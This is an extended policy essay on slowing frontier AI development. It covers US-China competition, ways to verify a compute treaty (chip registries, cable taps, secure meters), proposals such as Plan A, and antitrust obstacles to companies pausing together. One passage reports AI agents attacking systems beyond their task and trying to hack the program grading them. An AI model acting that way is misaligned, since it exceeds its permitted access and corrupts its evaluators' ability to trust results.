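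People who fear AI catastrophe disagree about what to do with the American lead. Anthropic wants to lengthen it, and argues in its paper that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped distillation. In a close race, it says, companies would feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate, while a longer lead would leave room for precautions and regulation. Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on safety, which it thinks would go best while America had a large advantage.

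The last point is open to doubt. A large advantage gives the United States more to bargain with and more time to catch cheating, but the weaker side may conclude that any agreement would make its weakness permanent. China's reaction in September suggests that the second effect is real.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project object that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long", so they think an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei seems to believe that the right choices at home would be enough, though Lifland notes that Amodei does not say so outright. They disagree mostly about how much extra time safety needs. If a year of careful work is enough, a country with a two-year lead could do it without losing its lead, but if the work takes ten years, even the lead in Anthropic's best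 scenario would be far too short.

A lead over China also doesn't make anyone safer unless the United States uses it to slow down. If the American government gained a two-year lead and then encouraged its companies to keep racing one another, it would have an advantage over China but no additional safety. Anthropic's paper covers how to obtain the lead in much more detail than who would decide to slow down, or when.

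If the United States paused first and negotiated afterward, it could lose its lead before reaching a deal. Arms control talks usually take years, and its present lead might last only a few months into a pause. China could agree to talk and keep building in the meantime. Lifland's fallback of resuming development would limit the loss, but it would require judging China's intentions quickly and on poor evidence. Starting negotiations before the pause would avoid the problem, but it would be a weaker signal that America was serious.

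The two strategies conflict over export controls. The controls are the main source of the lead that Anthropic wants, and Chinese commentators treat them as proof that pacing is a form of containment. Relaxing them is also among the most valuable concessions Washington could offer in exchange for a limit on training. But on Alexander's figures, large chip sales would cut the American advantage in compute to about twofold, which would leave a lead of only four to seven months if China later broke the deal. American negotiators would do better to begin with concessions they could take back, such as lower tariffs or access to American models.

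## Whether an agreement could be verified and enforced

In his 2023 essay, Andreessen argued that governments can guard plutonium because it is scarce, but that AI consists of mathematics and code, "the easiest material in the world to come by". He wrote that free online courses teach people how to build AI and that new open-source versions were appearing every day. He thought only a totalitarian state could stop AI from spreading, and pictured "jackbooted thugs in black helicopters seizing rogue GPUs", the graphics processors that run most AI.

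He is right that no inspector can take back the mathematics. But the thugs in his example are looking for chips, and the best AI chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about ten models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations by 2026. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that costs $30,000 to $40,000, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the chips ran at half that speed, a developer would need about 25,000 of them for three months to reach 10²⁶. The chips would cost close to a billion dollars and draw about 18 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is as much as 15,000 American homes use. Newer chips are faster, but the developer would still need thousands.

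Few companies can supply the most advanced chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips, and its only rivals are Samsung and Intel. Sastry, Heim and their co-authors (2024) gave an early full account of how governments could use compute to govern AI, and warned that a badly designed system could harm privacy and centralize power. Compute is suited to governing AI because outsiders can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, which they cannot do with an algorithm.

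Some people on Andreessen's side accept this. *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a newsletter post sympathetic to accelerationism, has a section headed "Hardware is Easy to Restrict". So the point about mathematics is a weak objection to limiting the largest training runs, though it becomes stronger as less hardware is needed.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks, both of which start with counting chips. Inspectors have to confirm that a country uses its declared chips as it says it does, and that it has no large undeclared collection.

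AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make advanced chips. Inspectors there could record a serial number for every AI chip, and each owner would then have to report when a chip was sold, moved or scrapped. This would reveal chips that disappeared on the way to a data center. Chips could still be hidden if a factory reported working ones as defective or a buyer falsely claimed that some had burned out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 such mechanisms, rates a chip registry as near-term, meaning that it needs engineering work but no new science.

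A timed signal can help check whether a chip is where a registry lists it. A trusted server sends a puzzle that only a device holding the chip's built-in secret key can solve, then times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometers away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A cheater could try to extract the key and put it in a decoy near the server. The basic version could be ready soon, but one that resists a determined government still needs research.

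Looking for secret data centers directly is harder. Infrared cameras can detect their heat, and satellites can photograph their construction, but a government could put one underground or inside an ordinary industrial site. National electricity figures don't help, because China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to Chhabra, about 22,000 times what the chips in the example above would draw. Smaller training runs are even harder to find. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, used about as much electricity as 125 American homes. A computer's heat and power use also look much the same whether it is training AI or simulating the climate, and Ansari found no study of how often these methods would raise false alarms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) therefore favors tracking chips over searching for secret sites.

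### Checking what declared chips are doing

Even if inspectors know where the chips are, they still need to distinguish serving customers from training a bigger model, because most proposals allow only the first.

Cloud companies already record power use, network traffic and chip-hours for billing. In earlier studies, software trained on such data identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody was trying to fool it. A cheater could disguise training by adding pointless calculations or varying the power use. The method works today among companies that cooperate, but nobody has shown that it would work on a hostile government.

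Repeating part of the training is a stronger check. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, with a record of the data. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats that part of the training on a computer that both sides trust, and checks whether it produces the next saved copy. A false record should fail this test, but the developer could still run a secret second job on the same chips. To rule that out, inspectors also need to know how much work the chips did in total, perhaps from power meters. This method is still being researched.

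Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a tap on every data cable that enters or leaves a data center. The taps compute hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the data. An auditor can later pick a fingerprint and demand the matching data, which goes to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to stop a cheater from sending the results of a secret job out through the cables. The design also tries to block subtler methods, such as hiding a message in the timing of signals. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but nobody has built one yet.

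The chips could also monitor themselves. H100s already count operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and an owner might tamper with the software that reads them. According to an estimate in Ansari's survey, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure meter, which would then take four more years to become common enough. If they started now, secure meters would be common enough in 2032 at the earliest, so anyone who expects superintelligence before then can't rely on them.

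No chip is completely tamper-proof. A government with the right laboratory could open one and rewire it, but would have to repeat this thousands of times. Inspectors could also cut open a sample of chips to look for signs of tampering. A back door added at the factory is more worrying because it could affect every chip the factory makes. Ansari thinks the realistic goal is for tampering to leave evidence.

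### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Human inspectors could start immediately. They can count chips, check seals and look for unexplained cables, and surprise visits make it harder to move equipment before they arrive. A government can still delay their entry, and they can't be everywhere. Repeated delays would be a warning, though an ambiguous one.

A large secret project also needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might talk. Whistleblower programs and interviews can reveal undeclared sites as well as misuse of declared ones. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively ready but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A ruthless government could pick a small team and threaten their families. AI that writes code may also let a project run with fewer people. Countries can also use spies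 without anyone's permission.

All these methods are imperfect, but an agreement can combine them. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a developer does better by pausing if its rival has more than a 71 percent chance of catching it cheating in time. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: features built into chips, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. If each layer had only a 20 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 74 percent. Without the three technical layers, each of the other three would need a 34 percent chance for the combined chance to exceed 71 percent.

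Those payoffs are hypothetical. The layers are also probably not fully independent, since a government that can silence whistleblowers can also coach the people whom inspectors interview. Still, verification can deter cheating even if it is far from perfect.

Most of this applies only to large data centers. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines workable approaches but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons. Even for data centers, much of the verification equipment does not exist. The Institute for Progress has recommended that the US government build a fully verifiable data center and fund verification research.

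### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose leaders think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, which could later admit other countries.

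The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that training DeepSeek's R1, which used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have been illegal. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

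Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, governments would track new chips from the factory and search for chips already sold, using purchase records, power data, intelligence agencies and police. Scher and colleagues don't think voluntary registration would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. The treaty would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site. At half speed, 16 H100s would need four years to reach the treaty's upper limit on training compute. But they would pass the lower limit in about two weeks, so the treaty would do little to detect medium-sized runs on small clusters.

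The treaty would also restrict research on more capable general AI and on ways to defeat the monitoring. Scher and colleagues call this "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, since better algorithms would let people build dangerous AI within the compute limits. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

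Members would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and sanctions. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If these measures failed, members could take further steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" AI development. This threat is credible against a small country, but less so against the United States or China, because attacking either could start a war. If one superpower cheated, the usual penalty would probably be that the other resumed development.

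The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of several years of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, and they propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. They thought the treaty would be technically sufficient if it took effect in 2025, but warned that it might not remain so. Once AI can automate AI research, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires much more intrusive checks. Lifland quotes Amodei, who wrote in November 2026 that AI could not yet build its own successor unaided but might be able to soon.

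### Plan A and caps on research compute

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A lets AI keep improving under a gradually rising limit, unlike the treaty, which its supporters call Plan S.

Scott Alexander listed the main rules of a proposed agreement between two governments in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026). Chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Anyone training AI would publish basic facts, such as the size of each run, and be able to prove what code they were using. Eventually either government could remotely halt the chips in data centers, including those in the other country. Phones and laptops would be exempt unless production grew enough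 to make them a risk. Alexander compared this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. The comparison is a fair answer to fears of a police state, but the medicine rules don't let a foreign government shut down American pharmacies. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a forum post, objects that the power to halt chips would let either country cripple the other's economy.

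*Introducing Plan A* sets a goal that each country be sure of where at least 98.5 percent of the other's chips are. Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* At that ratio, the 1.5 percent of American chips that could go unaccounted for would equal 13.5 percent of China's stock, so Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a stricter count of American chips.

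In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of the plan's defenders estimates that a secret project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. Better algorithms could make up the difference in about three years if efficiency tripled annually, as it has in the past. Plan A would help the secret project catch up, because it requires companies to publish their research. The defenders reply that the project would struggle to stay hidden, or to use the best legal AI for its research without someone noticing. Legal AI would also have improved in those three years, so reaching the old frontier might not give the cheater an advantage, whereas under a complete halt it could put the cheater ahead of everyone.

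A country could also start with its own companies. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave 5 percent for making AI more capable. Auditors would find it hard to tell safety research from other research, so under the proposal companies would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be paying for research that its competitors could use.

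Companies could still cheat by having a friendly customer generate training data and send it back. Larsen and Dean, who proposed the audited disclosures and 15 percent cap, admit that their basic auditing method is too weak to verify a slowdown. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, a company that reported 15 percent might be using 21 percent. That would be a serious breach, but much less than the 64 percent in their example of a company without a cap.

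Such disclosures would be useful even if governments preferred a different rule. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can break almost any limit on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. A company could break a required waiting period before a new model helps with research in the same way.

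The economist Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether companies need to cut capability research. In his model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best rule he tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. But the model sets a deadline for every advance in capability, which rules out the long delays that supporters of a pause want. The model therefore supports moving customers' compute to safety research more strongly than it supports rejecting a slowdown.

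### How a fixed threshold loses force

Any limit on training compute becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, reported that efficiency was doubling every eight to nine months, which is a 2.5- to 2.8-fold increase each year.

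The table applies the threefold rate to the treaty's limits. The second column gives the compute needed today to match a run of 10²⁴ operations in a later year. The other two columns show how far the limits would have to fall to keep AI at the same level.

| Years from now | Value of a 10²⁴ run in today's operations | Training limit needed | Unmonitored H100s allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 16 |
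| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 0.07 |

If the limit stayed at 10²⁴ operations, training a model as good as R1 would become legal after about 15 months. After five years, a legal training run could match one that now takes more than 10²⁶. Lowering the limit would prevent this, but by the third year even a single H100 would need monitoring. Scher and colleagues say that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and that monitoring them would be wrong even if it were possible. Andreessen's objection would then be largely correct.

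The proposed treaty restricts research to slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the restrictions halved the rate of progress, so that efficiency tripled every two years, a single H100 would become too powerful for the treaty to allow in about five years. A sudden breakthrough would shorten this. The transformer alone brought about two years' worth of progress at once.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers over time. Epoch AI projected over 200 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2030, up from about ten in 2026. Many of them would be far from the frontier, so inspectors would spend much of their time on models that no longer mattered. Regulators can't both raise the threshold to reduce this burden and lower it to keep up with better algorithms.

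Training compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do. A developer can give a finished model more computing time for each answer, or secretly train a large model and then train a smaller, legal one on its answers. Ansari concludes that regulators will eventually have to test capabilities as well as count operations. A cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to research avoids part of the problem, because it limits experiments as well as final training runs and doesn't require regulators to decide how many operations are dangerous. But a 15 percent cap still allows more research each year as the company buys more chips.

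### Scattered training, public models and smuggled chips

A developer can split a training run across chips in different places. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, on machines spread across continents. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, needed to exchange updates only every 38 minutes. Spreading out a training run this way makes it harder to detect from its power use or network traffic, though the developer still needs the chips.

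Scattering training across small clusters, which the treaty exempts, is already a way around a low threshold, but not yet a practical way to build the most powerful AI. Suppose a cheater has 16 H100s at each of 16 secret sites and loses no speed by spreading the work out. These 256 chips would cost about $8 million and reach the 10²⁴ limit in three months. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same time would take 1,600 sites. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that the largest successful decentralized run had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. He also reported Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

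No agreement can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. People can also fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), usually with less than 1 percent of the compute used to train it originally. For a model like R1, 16 H100s could do this in about two months. An agreement could therefore stop the release of better models, but AI would remain at least as capable as the best public model on the day the agreement took effect.

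Delay makes this starting point worse. Alexander thought open-weight models might, 6 to 12 months after he wrote, match Fable and Mythos, two Anthropic models that had raised fears about hacking. Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, which he accepted would be a real loss of freedom. He also suggested that companies might have stopped giving models away by then if each cost $10 billion to train.

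Smuggling is the best evidence that governments struggle to keep track of chips. The Institute for Progress projected that in 2026 the United States would add 31 times as much new compute as China without smuggling, but only ten times as much with it. This implies that smugglers would supply about two-thirds of China's new compute. Yet an assessment that Ansari cites calls the diversion of chips "relatively small and insignificant". Both can be true because the smuggled chips would provide only about 7 percent as much compute as the United States added. That much smuggling is tolerable if the aim is to stay ahead of China, but it would defeat a treaty that had to account for nearly every chip.

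Export controls were not designed to track each chip throughout its life. A smuggler who gets a chip past the first buyer has mostly succeeded, whereas under a treaty that buyer would have to show the chip at the next inspection. The US government has begun to close this gap. Alexander noted that since January 2026 it had required chipmakers to check their customers' identities and make sure those customers did the same with their own buyers. Chips that smugglers have already delivered are harder to account for, since no registry lists them. China would have to help find them but would have little reason to admit how many it had.

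### What happens when a pause ends

Accelerationists and some supporters of pacing also object that AI would leap forward when a pause ended, because chips and ideas would accumulate while nobody could use them for a large training run. People call this stored-up potential an overhang. The objection is a more precise version of Leicht's worry about resuming from a worse position.

Suppose a two-year pause stops only large training runs. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so at that rate developers could have 16 times as much for a single run by the end of the pause. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, they would be nine times as efficient by then. The first run after the pause could therefore use 144 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. Researchers would have had no intermediate models to learn from,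 and might not discover a dangerous ability until the new system already had it.

But developers would have reached the same 144-fold increase by the same date without a pause, so the overhang doesn't make AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. The pause gives researchers two years to study existing models without a new release every few months, but they lose the chance to study the models that would have been released during that time. This could be a bad trade if most safety problems appear only in more capable systems. It looks better if researchers already have more problems than they can solve, as they did in 2026.

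The 144-fold figure is also an upper estimate. Companies buy chips partly to train new models, so a pause would probably reduce demand for chips. The reduction might be small, since the AI Futures Project's simplest version of a pause would let companies use all their chips to serve paying customers. The project warns that companies might stockpile training data before a pause and would keep finding cheaper ways to run AI during it. Limits on research, as in the treaty, would reduce the ninefold gain from algorithms. If they eliminated that gain, the jump would be 16-fold.

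A pause can also end gradually. If regulators raised the limit on training fourfold every six months, developers would need about 21 months to use up a 144-fold overhang, and researchers could study each new generation. Plan A avoids most of the problem by letting the limit rise from the start.

Ending the agreement gradually works only if it survives that long. If it collapsed, both countries would have more chips than before and a strong reason to use them immediately. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in place could let a country that broke the treaty build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a country by a decade or more, but the researchers decided against this because people would lose the AI services they already use.

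## Whether AI companies can slow down together

A treaty between governments could take years to negotiate. Companies might reach an agreement sooner, because only a few of them, mostly American, train the most capable models. Their chief executives could in principle settle on a slower pace within weeks, without waiting for the Chinese government or for new inspection equipment. In September 2026 the leaders of four such companies said publicly that the industry should slow down, but all four companies continued developing AI.

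### Why a company keeps building

A company that slows down alone risks losing customers, staff and investors. Customers can switch chatbots in minutes. Anthropic became more exposed to investor pressure when it went public in November 2026.

Developers also trust themselves more than they trust one another. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each laboratory may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right, but a laboratory that sincerely holds this belief will see its own pause as helping a more reckless competitor.

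In an essay published by June 2026, Anthropic wrote that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society a way to decide what to do next. It said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way it could verify. If two companies each promise to stop once the other has stopped, both will carry on, so such a promise works only if somebody is willing to go first, as in the assurance game.

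Slowing down can be in AI companies' financial interest. The Korean news site iNews24 noted that in a slower race, companies could spend less on training while still earning from the models they had already released. It also reported that OpenAI had cited safety when it put off its stock market listing until 2027, although the New York Times had reported in June that the company was already considering a delay because of its valuation. Companies have more reason to keep to a joint slowdown if it would raise everyone's profits, but that shared incentive also makes the slowdown resemble a cartel.

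Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but objects that Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence to make it work, and that what Anthropic regards as the top is still "woefully inadequate". The mechanism is also harder to use for spreading a slower pace than for spreading testing practices, because a company that copies a delay falls behind every rival that doesn't.

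### Promises made from 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. No laboratory paused. According to Felstead, this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

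This failure, which believers in the race argument often cite, is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute asked for a pause that outsiders could verify but offered no way to verify one, so its letter was only an appeal and did not test whether an agreement would work. OpenAI may also have had little to stop, since Altman said in April 2023 that it was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Some developers also disagreed with the idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. He compares studying the dangers of AI on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

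Companies came closer to a joint promise in May 2024, when 16 of them signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised that before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risk below that level.

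About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by spring 2025. Whether they kept the more important promise is hard to tell, because each company sets its own threshold, judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, and can rewrite the framework. Some have revised theirs to account for what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The law firm Cravath (2026) reported in a newsletter that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous work in cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

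These clauses are good evidence for the race argument, since the companies wrote it into their own rules. They also leave little of the original promise, because a company that will hold back only if it has a significant lead may never have to when the leading developers are within a few months of one another.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter referred to "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The employees asked for less than the Future of Life Institute had, because they wanted the means to slow down later rather than an immediate halt. Their request also suits the problem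 better, because a company that is afraid to slow down alone needs a way to confirm that others are slowing down too.

### Amodei's September plan and the replies

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, after two developments changed his mind about slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

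His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, roughly the access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
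3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators, whatever its rivals did. This was a sensible first step, because admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than pausing, and it gives rivals a way to learn whether the company has kept its word. Banks already have a similar arrangement, with government supervisors working among their staff.

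Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed the same day. President Trump disagreed, calling the push a plot and asking why the industry's leaders wanted rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if strongly applied. A week after the essay, he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details.

David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar until March and now chaired the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wrote that they were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". But he told them to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop demanding an approval process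 that would override product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products do. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Sacks has a point that nobody forces Anthropic or OpenAI to train the next model. But if he meant that each company should decide separately, they still face the problem of who goes first. If he meant that they should decide together, he was recommending the kind of agreement that American law is most likely to punish.

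Although the president rejected calls to limit AI, his administration accepted part of the plan. Amodei says that a later White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Such evaluators would help companies check on one another.

### How antitrust law treats a joint pause

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal *per se*, which means that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. A joint pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

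Even if a court agreed to consider safety in an antitrust case, it might not accept it as a defense. A society of engineers once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because its risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't the companies' customers. But a company that loses an antitrust case pays triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even when federal officials choose not to.

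The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a company stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and tells its rivals, who stop work on similar models until someone finds a fix. If every company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also no assurance that anyone will stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, although one company's failed test still holds up another company's product. A formal pact carries the most risk. Binding commitments, notices to rivals, verification and penalties for defection would make a pause work, but a plaintiff could use all of them to prove that the companies had made an agreement.

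The first lawsuit came six days later, on September 18, when four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would under competition, which reduces the value of a subscription. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private deals between powerful companies governed its safety.

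The case may well fail, because the subscribers have to prove an actual agreement, and four executives publicly endorsing an essay may not amount to one. But the subscribers sued before any of the companies had announced a joint limit, so a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against even meeting to discuss one.

Amodei had expected this and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver to start work. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called the request "moat-digging". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who is often hostile to technology companies, had already said that "there is no world"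 in which he would agree to an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted that companies could sincerely want both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

Critics outside the government also attacked the request. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call it "a ruse". In *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, Allyn (2026) reports the worry that a slowdown among the largest companies would consolidate their power just as others were trying to catch up.

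Some lawyers think the companies need no exemption from antitrust law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum, hardly any of whom wanted Congress to write an exemption. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The experts most often suggested guidance from the antitrust agencies, such as a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a particular plan. Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also believes that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

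They are probably right about sharing test results or security methods. A promise by several companies to delay their products is much harder to fit within existing law. A business review letter would help less than it seems to, because it describes only what the Justice Department intends to do and would not stop subscribers from suing.

A statute would remove most of the difficulty. If Congress required every frontier developer to stop at a given threshold, Felstead writes, a company that obeyed would plainly not be conspiring with its competitors. It would also settle who goes first, because all American companies would be bound on the same day. Antitrust law is therefore a strong objection to a private pact but hardly one to regulation.

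### The November proposals

Amodei asked for such a statute on November 30, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organizations would test the models, and the government could block any release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.

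The fourth part is a speed limit meant to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds the next without any human involvement or understanding. After finishing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to make future models more capable. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Amodei's wording restricts only that use, so the company could presumably sell the model in the meantime, and the wait would cost it much less than a delayed release.

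The last part, pacing itself, would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland and his colleagues would rather cap the compute used for research. They doubt that anyone can yet measure risk well enough to avoid contested judgments about which models to block. They would still give the government the power to block models, because they trust the companies' judgment less.

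Amodei also answered Sacks's objection to an approval process that replaced product liability. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei calls for regulation in addition to existing liability rules and says that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz agrees with him that liability is vital but not enough on its own. One reason is that a company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter it from taking risks that could cause far more damage than that.

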